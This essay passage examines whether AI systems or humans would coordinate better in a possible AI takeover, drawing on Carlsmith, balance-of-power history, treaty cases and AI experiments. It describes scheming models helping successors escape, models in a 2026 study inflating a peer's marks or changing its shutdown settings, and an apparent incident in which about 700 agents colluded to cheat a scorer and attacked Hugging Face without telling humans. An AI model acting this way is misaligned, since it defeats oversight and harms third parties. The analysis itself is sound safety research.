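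Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever able to take over. The obvious way to hold back a very powerful agent is to set other powerful agents against it. In the case of the two states and three firms, this means asking firm Y's model to hunt for the missing copies of firm X's model. But if humans can contain agent A only with the help of agents B, C and D, a coalition of all four may be strong enough to take over.

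Carlsmith points out that this doesn't follow automatically, because B, C and D may be unable to coordinate with A even if they want to. They might have no way to communicate without humans watching. Humans could also rely less on agents, by using AI tools without goals or by favouring technology that makes defence easier than attack. He expects these measures to work less well against highly superintelligent agents that interact in ways humans can't follow.

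In the correlation cases, the AIs don't have to form a coalition. Suppose copies of X's model escape in state A, and a few days later copies of Z's model escape in state B, without either group knowing about the other. The two groups might fight over the same servers. Humans could still lose control if enough escapes like these happened before they could deal with any of them. If six months passed between the two escapes, humans might well have contained the first before the second began.

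It would be a strange coincidence if many AIs did this independently in the same hour, but it is easier to imagine over a few weeks. A war between A and B could make a grab for power more promising for many AIs at once. The first escape could also prompt other AIs to escape if they feared a crackdown or saw a chance to join the winner. Carlsmith admits that this last possibility blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers.

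The double-standard complaint is weakest here, because the AIs only need to be dangerous in similar ways at similar times. Anyone making this argument still has to explain why so many AIs would go wrong within the same period. Human disunity matters a great deal here, because wars can provide the opportunity and rival governments may be slow to help each other deal with the first escape.

### How easy a takeover would have to be

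An AI with the power to take over also needs a reason to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith lists what would make the attempt rational. The AI has to be able to plan, its behaviour has to follow from its plans, and it has to stick to them and consider taking over as an option. It also has to care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. For example, an AI that only wants to deliver a coffee in the next five minutes has no use for a plan that takes a year.

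Even then, the AI has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best peaceful alternative. Carlsmith identifies five things that affect this choice:

- how satisfied it would be with the peaceful alternative
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks success is
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

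Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worry, which he associates with Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies heavily on takeover being very easy. If an AI is almost certain to succeed, it can ignore the consequences of failure. If it has many different routes to success, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. It then needs only a slight preference for being in charge to attempt a takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that it has made one. Carlsmith finds the silliness of the example instructive because it shows how little Bostrom imagines an AI would have to risk or give up to take over.

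If takeover is harder, an AI may need partners, who may want a share of the control. Suppose an AI has no scruples and values complete control at 100, a peaceful life under human control at 30 and failure at 0. Alone, it has a 20 per cent chance of success, so an attempt is worth 20 and it prefers the peaceful life. With four other AIs, its chance rises to 90 per cent. If all five want different things and would divide the world equally, its share is worth 20, so the attempt is worth only 18 and it still prefers the peaceful life. If all five want exactly the same thing, they have nothing to divide, so the attempt is worth 90 and it joins.

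The numbers are made up, and an AI that would be nearly as happy with a fifth of the world as with all of it would choose differently. But they show why shared aims matter so much to the argument, and why it is not enough to say that AIs would be stronger together. Carlsmith says that sharing power with AIs that have different values would probably leave each AI with less. He also says that the classic arguments neglect takeovers that require several AIs to coordinate, and he calls this an important weak point.

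In a later essay, Carlsmith says that such a story has to explain why all the AIs involved are misaligned, why they are able to coordinate, and why coordinating is in their interests. It also has to explain why they would choose each other as partners, when some of them might do better by working with a group of humans and keeping a real share of power.

The classic argument is about a single superintelligence, so it doesn't assume that AIs will unite. Its questionable assumption is that takeover would be easy. According to Carlsmith, its advocates don't always state that the AI would have a wide variety of ways to win, though the argument needs this to explain why the AI's scruples wouldn't stop it. If they drop that assumption and say that several AIs would take over together, they also have to explain why those AIs would cooperate.

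## How well humans unite against a common danger

Anyone who expects humans to unite against an AI takeover also has to explain why they would cooperate. States have handled some shared dangers well and others badly, and the size of the danger doesn't explain the difference.

### What it takes to coordinate

Coordination capacity is how well a population can agree on a joint plan, carry it out and deter defectors. It has five parts. On the night when copies of firm X's model escape in state A, for example, a joint response with state B would need:

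- agreement that the danger exists: B has to believe that the copies escaped, and that A isn't disguising a cyberattack
- shared aims: both states have to want the copies stopped more than they want an advantage over each other
- communication: officials with the power to act have to reach each other in time
- binding commitments: if A shuts down the model its army relies on, it needs more than B's word that B won't take advantage
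- detection and punishment of defectors: if B quietly keeps some of the copies for its own use, A has to be able to find out and make B regret it

Humans communicate very well. Heads of government can speak to each other within minutes, and language is hardly an obstacle. Humans are also good at making binding commitments inside a country, where courts enforce contracts and police catch thieves. No court or police force can reliably enforce commitments on a nuclear power, so promises between such states tend to last only while each expects to lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. How much people agree about the danger and share the same aims varies enormously from case to case.

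One weak part can spoil a plan even if the other four are strong. If each part independently had an 80 per cent chance of holding up, all five would hold up only about 33 per cent of the time. In practice the parts affect each other. A government that can catch cheats has less to fear from making a deal, and a frightening enough danger may bring people's aims closer together.

### Free riders

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups often fail to pursue an interest all their members share. If everyone benefits from a result whether or not they helped achieve it, each member would like the others to do the work. A member who helps gives up their own time or money but receives only a fraction of the benefit.

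Suppose that a worldwide system for detecting escaped AIs costs 30 units and is worth 100 units to the world. If a hundred states would each gain 1 unit, none of them will pay for the system alone. If one state would gain 40 units, it gains by paying the full cost, even if the others contribute nothing. Olson therefore expected small groups, and groups with a very large member, to do better than large groups of equals.

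This is mildly encouraging for AI, since a few firms in two countries build most of the strongest systems. But those countries may also have the most to gain from pressing ahead. The state with 40 units at stake won't pay for the detection system if it expects to lose more from slowing its own AI programme than it gains from the system.

Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributes. A trade union might offer legal help only to members who pay their dues. The equivalent for AI could be to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections, though sellers would have to give up sales to countries that refuse.

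### Balancing and joining

Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades: how states respond when a rising power threatens all of its neighbours at once. The neighbours can *balance* against it, by forming an alliance or building up their own strength, or they can join it (often called *bandwagoning*). According to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019), the theorist Kenneth Waltz held that balancing makes lasting domination by one power nearly impossible.

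Stephen Walt modified this view in 1987. He argued that states balance against threats, and that a state's strength is only part of what makes it threatening. Its neighbours also consider how close it is, how well it can attack and what it seems to intend. Walt thought balancing was the usual response, though weak states with no useful allies might have to give in. Randall Schweller objected in 1994 that this explains states that want to be safe, but not states that want more than they have. Those may join the stronger side for a share of the winnings, as Italy did when it entered the war in June 1940 with France already collapsing. (Individuals can make the same choice, for reasons of their own.)

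According to *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), if balance-of-power theory is right, states close to a rising power should do more to balance against it than distant ones, because they are likely to be its first victims and can defend themselves without moving their armies far. Strong states should also do more than weak ones, whose help would make little difference.

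Distance is a much less useful guide to how states would respond to AI, because escaped copies could run on servers in almost any country. States might all consider themselves close to the danger and act early, or they might all assume that the copies were mainly a problem for whoever trained them.

It may also be unclear which power is the rising one. As Kaufman and Little's book points out, when several states seek dominance, a coalition that holds one of them back may help another to win. If B's leaders think the threat is A's lead in AI, they will balance against A by building their own systems faster. That could be sensible if the danger is A, but disastrous if the danger is AI systems that neither state can control.

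### Coalitions against rising powers

If states nearly always managed to stop a rising power, that would be a good reason to expect them to stop a rising AI. The evidence for balance of power theory came mostly from Europe, where, according to Oxford University Press, attempts at long-term domination failed repeatedly for a thousand years. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory outside Europe. The nine scholars wrote eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. The cases include the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A companion book edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth sets out the design of the study.

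Kaufman and colleagues derive two predictions from balance-of-power theory. The first is that the system should end up with at least two great powers, and any system with a single dominant state should be unstable. The second is that as one state pulls ahead, others should ally against it, strengthen themselves and copy its best weapons and methods. Testing the second prediction as well is generous to the theory, because a coalition might try hard to stop an empire and still lose. However, a king who allies with the rising empire against a local rival counts as having joined the empire, even if he sees the alliance as preserving the balance of power.

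Kaufman and colleagues write that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Wohlforth and colleagues conclude that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. The book also surveys more than forty state systems over 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press, this wider survey found balanced and unbalanced systems about equally common, with Europe an exception because no single power came to dominate it. In China, the other Warring States failed to stop Qin, which had conquered them all by 221 BC.

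These failures have several plausible causes. States share the benefits of balancing whether or not they contribute, so each is tempted to free ride. Kaufman and colleagues add that states may not know which power is most dangerous until late. Reforms that would strengthen a state often threaten powerful people inside it. A rising power can also exploit its opponents' rivalries.

Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review essay on four books about the subject, similarly says that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the books' combined evidence. A weaker version might survive, in which states do balance but do not necessarily produce a balance of power.

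It is debatable how far these cases apply to AI. A city that submitted to Rome could keep its temples, its families and often its local rulers, so it had less reason to fight than people facing extinction. On the other hand, the opponents of Assyria and Qin had decades to notice what was happening. The historical counts also don't isolate the effect of unity, since one state may dominate simply because it is much bigger than the others. I take them as a warning against assuming that a common threat produces an effective coalition, but we can't use them to estimate how likely humans are to fail against AI.

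### Common enemies in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether a shared task or a shared enemy changes how people feel about each other. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys to a summer camp in Oklahoma and split them into two groups, which soon became hostile to each other. Eating and watching films together didn't help. Relations improved after the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failure of the camp's water supply. Sherif called such shared aims *superordinate goals*. The experiment was very small, and the staff had created both the conflict and the problems that eased it.

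In *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) tested their suspicion that thinking about robots would make the differences between humans seem smaller. In a newspaper commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, Jackson, Gray and Castelo (2020) compared the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which an alien attack unites the people of Earth.

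Their six studies had about 3,000 participants in total, many of them recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

| Study | People | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Asked how anxious people felt about robots and about other human groups | People more anxious about robots were somewhat less prejudiced |
| 2 | 323 | Gave people an article saying robots were taking jobs, or one calling this a myth | Slightly less prejudice on two measures; the third result was not statistically significant |
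| 3 | 599 | Asked people to rate human groups for roles such as doctor or child's spouse, with or without a robot to rate as well | Ratings of human groups were 7.7 points higher out of 100 with the robot |
| 4 | 729 | Had people share out bonuses in an imaginary community, with or without robot members | The gap between Black and White workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
| 5 | 583 | Had people write about robots, a time they felt anxious, or breakfast | People identified with more human groups, but were no less prejudiced overall |
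| 6 | 607 | Gave people a short text about robots marrying people and running for office, or a neutral one | People felt closer to humanity and rated other groups 5.2 points higher |

The average effect across the studies was about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. Some results also have simpler explanations. Almost any human may seem a better son-in-law when compared with a humanoid robot, so the third study's results might partly reflect how people use a rating scale. In the second study, the researchers excluded 75 people who failed questions about the article, and the two significant results only just passed the usual threshold.

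All six studies come from one team, and effects this small need independent replication. Related research is mixed. *Perspective Taking and Non-Human Groups* cites a 2020 study by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz suggesting that a perceived threat from AI could worsen attitudes towards other human groups, and says the direction of the effect is not yet fully understood. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes how competition for jobs has strained relations between native-born workers and immigrants.

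Jackson and colleagues found something similar in their own data from 37 countries. Explicit prejudice had risen more in the countries that automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment had risen too. They suggest that people may feel more united when they see robots as a separate group, and more divided when they see automation as competition for jobs.

Even a reliable drop in prejudice would not be enough to form a coalition. It might help with shared aims, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to check whether a foreign government is keeping its promises.

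### Ozone and vaccines

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of states acting together against a global danger. Chlorofluorocarbons were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning for years, but in 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut production. They later extended the cuts to a near-total phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

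The treaty dealt with free riding directly. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so those countries lost trade by refusing to join. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped them pay for substitutes. The United States also had a strong reason to act whatever others did, because official estimates put the value of preventing skin cancers there far above the cost of acting. This made it close to Olson's case of a large member that provides a shared good even if the others contribute nothing.

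Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

Most governments also agreed that COVID-19 was dangerous. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks of the first reported cases, and most governments joined COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them among countries. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but didn't deliver its first billion until January 2022. By then most people in rich countries had received two doses, while only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received any.

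Commitment and enforcement were weak. Rich countries supported COVAX while signing their own contracts with manufacturers, and some ordered enough doses for several times their population. India, which was supposed to supply many of COVAX's doses, held back exports in the spring of 2021 during a huge wave of infections at home. None of these countries faced a serious penalty. It is hard to imagine any elected leader telling frightened voters to wait so that foreigners could be vaccinated first.

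Aims also differed once there were vaccines to share out. Everybody wanted the pandemic to end, but countries were competing for a limited supply, so a dose given in Toronto was unavailable in Kampala. Protecting the ozone layer did not involve this competition, and industry was able to develop substitutes for CFCs.

AI resembles CFCs in that a few firms make the dangerous product, so there are few parties to persuade. It resembles vaccines in that each government has a strong reason to want the product first. There may also be no safer substitute that offers the same military or commercial advantage.

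### Whether people agree that AI is dangerous

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024 and asked each what worried them most about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 11 per cent for malicious use, 10 per cent for misuse and 9 per cent for misinformation. Overall, 87 per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

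The 3 per cent figure is easy to misuse, because a researcher who thought there was a one in ten chance of extinction could still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, which some people would count as the same concern. Fewer than one in twelve invited researchers replied, and the survey is over two years old. Still, the survey suggests that in 2024 most of the people closest to the technology were not mainly worried about the danger that a coalition of all humanity would exist to prevent.

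The American public seems more worried. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until somebody proves it safe. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Democrats and Republicans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the survey. Respondents read a description that mentioned "extreme risks" before answering questions about superhuman AI.

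About 66 per cent of the same respondents called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, while 59 per cent called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least a quarter gave both answers. A politician could therefore cite the survey to support either a pause or a race.

It matters whether experts disagree about facts or values, because evidence can settle factual disputes more easily. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. On existential risk, the analysis found 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral conclusions. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments by different speakers, and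 classified 82 per cent of the pairs as having incompatible conclusions.

The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for any one actor to gain a lasting decisive advantage. Yampolskiy thinks systems will keep improving and modifying themselves until nobody can guarantee control, and that humans will get no second chance. Podcast guests don't represent humanity, but the finding suggests that among experts, disagreement about the danger is a bigger obstacle than differing aims. The most convincing evidence about a takeover might also come too late to be useful.

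### Promises about the pace of AI

By October 2026, the heads of the leading AI firms had talked a good deal about slowing down. In September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI firms, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the general aim and pledged that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Musk, whose company also builds AI models, wrote that "Dario is right."

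Anthropic and OpenAI thus made a promise about the one proposal that each could carry out alone. Slowing the whole industry is harder, because a firm that slows down by itself may lose customers to the others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though Meta had postponed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

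On 29 September Trump and six technology firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each firm's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

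Employees, journalists and customers can embarrass a firm that breaks a public promise, and an outside auditor may notice things that a rival would like to know. But a firm that expects to win the whole market by breaking its promise may accept the embarrassment. Some AI rules have legal force, such as the European Union's AI Act, which allows regulators to fine firms. But that law applies to systems sold or used in the EU, and it doesn't commit the United States or China to slow down.

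The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that in late September the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. On the night of the escape, such a channel could help B's leaders find out whether A was attacking or under attack.

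A binding limit would also need a way to catch cheats. Air samples revealed the factories making CFC-11, but a secret training run leaves no chemical trace. A large run does use a lot of electricity, so satellites and power records might expose it. They wouldn't show what the model was for, or whether its developers had kept their promises about how to train it.

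## How well AI systems act together, compared with humans

Rival governments find it hard to trust each other's promises about AI, partly because they can't inspect each other's secret training runs. AI systems might trust each other more easily, because they could share the same aims or perhaps read each other's code. Karnofsky's argument depends on them cooperating for some reason like these. The debate about whether AI systems would cooperate was mostly theoretical until July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents began working together without permission and left a detailed record of what they did.

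### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same parameters, so one would naturally expect them to want the same things. Some people conclude that a million copies are closer to being a single agent than any nation is, since no two citizens are as alike as two copies. A firm can also change every copy at once by releasing a new version, while a government has to persuade its citizens to change their minds.

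Being alike would help copies of an AI system keep a secret. Suppose a plot involves 100 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is about 37 per cent. With 1,000 people it is less than 0.01 per cent. If the plotters are copies that all make the same decision, the chance stays at 99 per cent however many there are.

Real copies of a model would differ somewhat. Developers adjust a model in post-training, the stage after its main training, and customers may adjust it again. A version that negotiates for landlords and a version that advises tenants could start from the same parameters and end up with different aims. Even identical copies may act differently because they see different information. One that has just read an engineer's emails about an inspection may avoid drawing attention to itself while the others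 carry on.

Identical copies could still compete for hardware if each cared only about its own survival. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. Two thirsty people with one glass of water might fight over it because they have the same desire. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks copies could well have indexical preferences, and says he hasn't seen a strong argument that copies would automatically unite.

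A 2024 experiment gives him some support. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of 12 copies play a game in which each copy could give money away and the recipient got twice as much. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each copy does better by keeping its money. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet copies learned to cooperate much better than groups of GPT-4o copies. When players could also pay to punish each other, only the Claude groups did better as a result. Firms have since replaced these models, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that being copies was not enough to make players cooperate.

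Comparing a million AI copies to a nation also confuses similarity with organisation. The copies would be much more alike than citizens are, but they would lack a nation's courts, police and government unless someone set these up.

### Values from similar training

Firms train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so AIs from different firms could end up with similar values. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He imagines a future model, GPT-6, deciding whether to help its successor GPT-8 escape. He expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to GPT-8's, or to those of a similarly trained model from a rival firm, than to any given human's. If the models' values are close enough, GPT-6 could help GPT-8 without a deal, because GPT-8 would use its power to pursue goals they share.

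AI systems could gain by helping each other take control from humans if each preferred the other AIs to humans, which is a much weaker condition than having the same aims. Suppose GPT-6 valued a world that it ran itself at 100, a world run by GPT-8 at 40 and a world run by humans at 10. It would gain by helping GPT-8, even though it would get less than half of what it wants. If it valued GPT-8's world at only 5, it would do better to leave humans in charge.

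Carlsmith finds this one of the most worrying ways AIs might come to work together, but he also gives a reason to doubt it. Post-training may shape an AI's motives so strongly that AIs differ from each other even more than humans do. Rival developers and users would divide them further, especially if the users were rival armies.

A joint takeover might also leave a weaker AI with nothing. In Carlsmith's example, a model at a second-tier firm expects a general AI uprising in a few years. It could behave well until the uprising and then join in, but by then a great many AIs would be competing for power, and stronger ones might shut it out altogether.

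### Reading each other's code

AIs with different aims could still make a deal if each could verify that the other would keep it. Carlsmith discusses a story by Yudkowsky in which one AI secretly wants to make as many paperclips as possible and another secretly wants to make staples. The paperclip AI is given the job of checking the staple AI's code, and finds a hidden commitment to share the world with the paperclip AI after a takeover. Presumably it doesn't tell the humans.

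For AIs like today's, the story assumes that the staple AI can rewrite its own parameters so that the commitment really binds it, and that the paperclip AI understands neural networks well enough to check this. It probably also assumes that humans lack the same understanding, perhaps because AIs doing research for them have hidden their best results. Carlsmith thinks the first two are especially strong assumptions for networks only somewhat smarter than people. Yudkowsky generally has superintelligences in mind, for which the assumptions are easier to accept.

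A deal is harder still when the parties never meet. GPT-6 might leave a weakness in some software that GPT-8 could later use to escape, hoping for a share of the power in return. But GPT-8 may not exist yet, and once it had escaped it could keep everything. Yudkowsky's answer relies on an unusual theory of rational choice. GPT-6 helps only if it predicts that GPT-8 will share the power. GPT-8 later reasons that GPT-6 would not have helped an AI that wouldn't share, so it shares. This could only work if GPT-6 was very good at predicting the choices of an AI that nobody had built yet.

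Barnett thinks this answer misunderstands why coordination is hard. He thinks most of the difficulty is in getting messages and work to the right place at the right time without waste, which is why large organisations often become less efficient as they grow. In his view, a better theory of choice would not help much with this problem.

Carlsmith warns that some analyses, notably Yudkowsky's, "assume too quickly" that such commitments will be feasible. He also doubts that all the AIs that matter would obviously choose to unite against humans, who will start out with most of the power. He still thinks AI coordination deserves serious attention, because humans would have a big problem if misaligned AIs with different values found it easy to cooperate.

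### Merging, and growing better at it

Some people expect AIs to go further and merge. Engineers already combine models by mixing their parameters, which is much easier than joining two brains. Barnett says that current AIs can't merge, but he uses a stricter definition, in which two agents become one that pursues a compromise between their aims. He doubts that mixing parameters reliably achieves this.

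He also argues that the ability to coordinate grows gradually. If this holds for AIs, power should gradually concentrate in fewer and larger groups of them. People would see this happening and could pull back before the harm became extreme. If humans do hand over control of the world, he expects them to do so when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people and far from perfectly. On this view, AIs that cooperate flawlessly would be a problem for our cleverer descendants.

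Seeing a problem does not ensure that people will fix it. People have known about ransomware for decades, and it is still a thriving business. Governments might be able to respond if AI coordination improved over thirty years, but they might not if it improved over three. AIs also may not need to coordinate perfectly. Many human coups have succeeded even though the conspirators were quarrelsome and badly organised.

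Coup plotters also have a reason to distrust one another that better communication would not remove. Someone who invites you to overthrow the government is proposing to break many promises, so you may doubt the ones they make to you. AIs plotting against their developers would have the same reason for suspicion. Training AIs to be more cooperative therefore may or may not make a takeover more likely, depending on whether they learn to keep their word to humans or mainly to one another.

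### Loyalty to AIs as a group

AIs might act together without shared values or deals if they cared about AIs as a group. Humans often form loyalties based on superficial similarities, and Carlsmith allows that AIs might do something similar, or come to see the liberation of AIs as good in itself. But he points out that this is a very specific aim. The usual argument for expecting AIs to seek power is that power is useful for almost any aim, so we don't have to guess which one an AI will have. Predicting that AIs will be loyal to AIs as a group requires such a guess. He also thinks the comparison with human tribes risks treating AIs too much like people.

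Some evidence suggests that AIs favour other AIs in a weak sense. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between products, research papers and films from short descriptions. The models tended to prefer items that a language model had described, and did so more than human judges did. This could matter a lot to a person whose job application competes with one written by an AI. It isn't much evidence of loyalty, because the models may just be responding to the style.

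In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to loyalty. They put seven models from several firms in situations where doing their job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. The models sometimes protected it, for instance by inflating its marks or changing the shutdown settings. They did this even for a model that had been uncooperative, though more for one that had been helpful.

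The researchers constructed these situations, so the results don't show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use. It is also unclear why the models did it. They might have been imitating stories about robots, or applying a general rule against harming others. A model that spares another AI because of such a rule might also spare humans.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on over 70,000 messages and files, and on records of about 1,300 agents' actions and reasoning.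 Two of the three investigators work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AIs under control.

The agents were trying to pass a test. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing them anyway. They were looking for information about the scorer at Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, describes the attack as an offshoot of this joint effort to cheat.

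| What the agents did | How many |
|---|---|
| Started the test | Tens of thousands |
| Used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | About 700 |
| Had used the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533, of which over 90 per cent joined |
| Refused outright on ethical grounds | One known case |
| Considered telling a human | Between three and six |
| Told a human | None found |

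The agents on the board were less divided than the overall participation rate suggests, even though only 700 of them, or 58 per cent, took part. At most 53 of the 533 agents already established there stayed out, so most of the 500 or so that did not take part came from outside this group. Some of the earliest had finished their runs before the attack started. Others kept looking for different ways to cheat, and a small fraction worked on their own tasks. Most of the agents that never used the board probably never found it, so they can't be counted as objectors.

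Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions, and some considered whether it was ethical. One decided that it was malicious and stayed out. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but continued the rest of the attack. A third asked the other agents about emailing a researcher to request access to some data. One of them vetoed the email because it would be manipulating a real person, and the third agent dropped the idea. More often, agents noticed the ethical problem and continued. One observed that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking too.

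The few agents that thought about telling a human decided it wasn't their job, or saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board, which was used by the same agents they were concerned about.

### How united the agents were

The agents organised themselves remarkably fast for a population with no government and no history. They divided up the work, appointed owners for shared projects and developed rules for asking others to stop. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and nine of the 30 agents that investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free riding, although Olson would have expected many agents to enjoy the results and leave the work to others. Some agents even risked their own chances of passing by running experiments to give the others useful information.

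These sacrifices were often small. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway for something they had already done. Even so, one of these volunteers promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. It seems to have gone ahead only after another agent told it that it had no score to lose and pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that first proposed a different kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before handing in its work, to avoid risking its result.

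Wijk and colleagues also had AI tools classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The tools found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. Most of the agents were working together because they had the same problem.

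The agents also had nothing to compete for, since one agent passing the test did not stop another from passing, and a trick that worked for one might work for all. A takeover would be different if the AIs wanted different things, because any power one gained would be unavailable to the others. The incident shows that AIs can cooperate on a large scale when their interests hardly conflict, but it doesn't show what they would do when their interests seriously conflict.

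The agents were very similar, too. About 95 per cent of those in the attack were copies of a single research model inside OpenAI, and about 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The attack therefore supports the view that copies can work together, but provides very little evidence about AIs from rival firms. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have been applying that training. Most of the agents on the board had impossible tasks and had gone looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample.

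The agents sometimes failed to cooperate well. One announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then started signing their messages with cryptographic keys, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents that trust each other's findings can spread errors as efficiently as discoveries. The agents' most damaging mistake was a shared one. Within hours they had worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they believed that the scorer would check how they got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next few days trying to get around it and attacked a real company in the process.

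These findings also call for caution because the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to read the records, which were far too long for three people to read in six days. The model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but could not rule this out. The basic participation figures are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

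### Teams that get in each other's way

Researchers who put AI agents into teams have often had disappointing results. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents over 600 jobs in which each agent had to add its own feature to the same piece of software. On average, the success rate was about 30 per cent lower when two agents shared the work than when one agent did both parts. Although the agents had no conflict of interest, they sent vague or badly timed messages, misunderstood each other's plans and sometimes failed to do what they had promised.

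Cemri, Pan and colleagues found similar problems when they studied seven popular systems for running teams of AI agents. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) describes 14 ways these systems fail. Agents sometimes kept useful information to themselves, ignored what a teammate had told them or stopped before anyone had checked the work.

Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent seems to depend largely on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 set-ups. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate pieces, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse.

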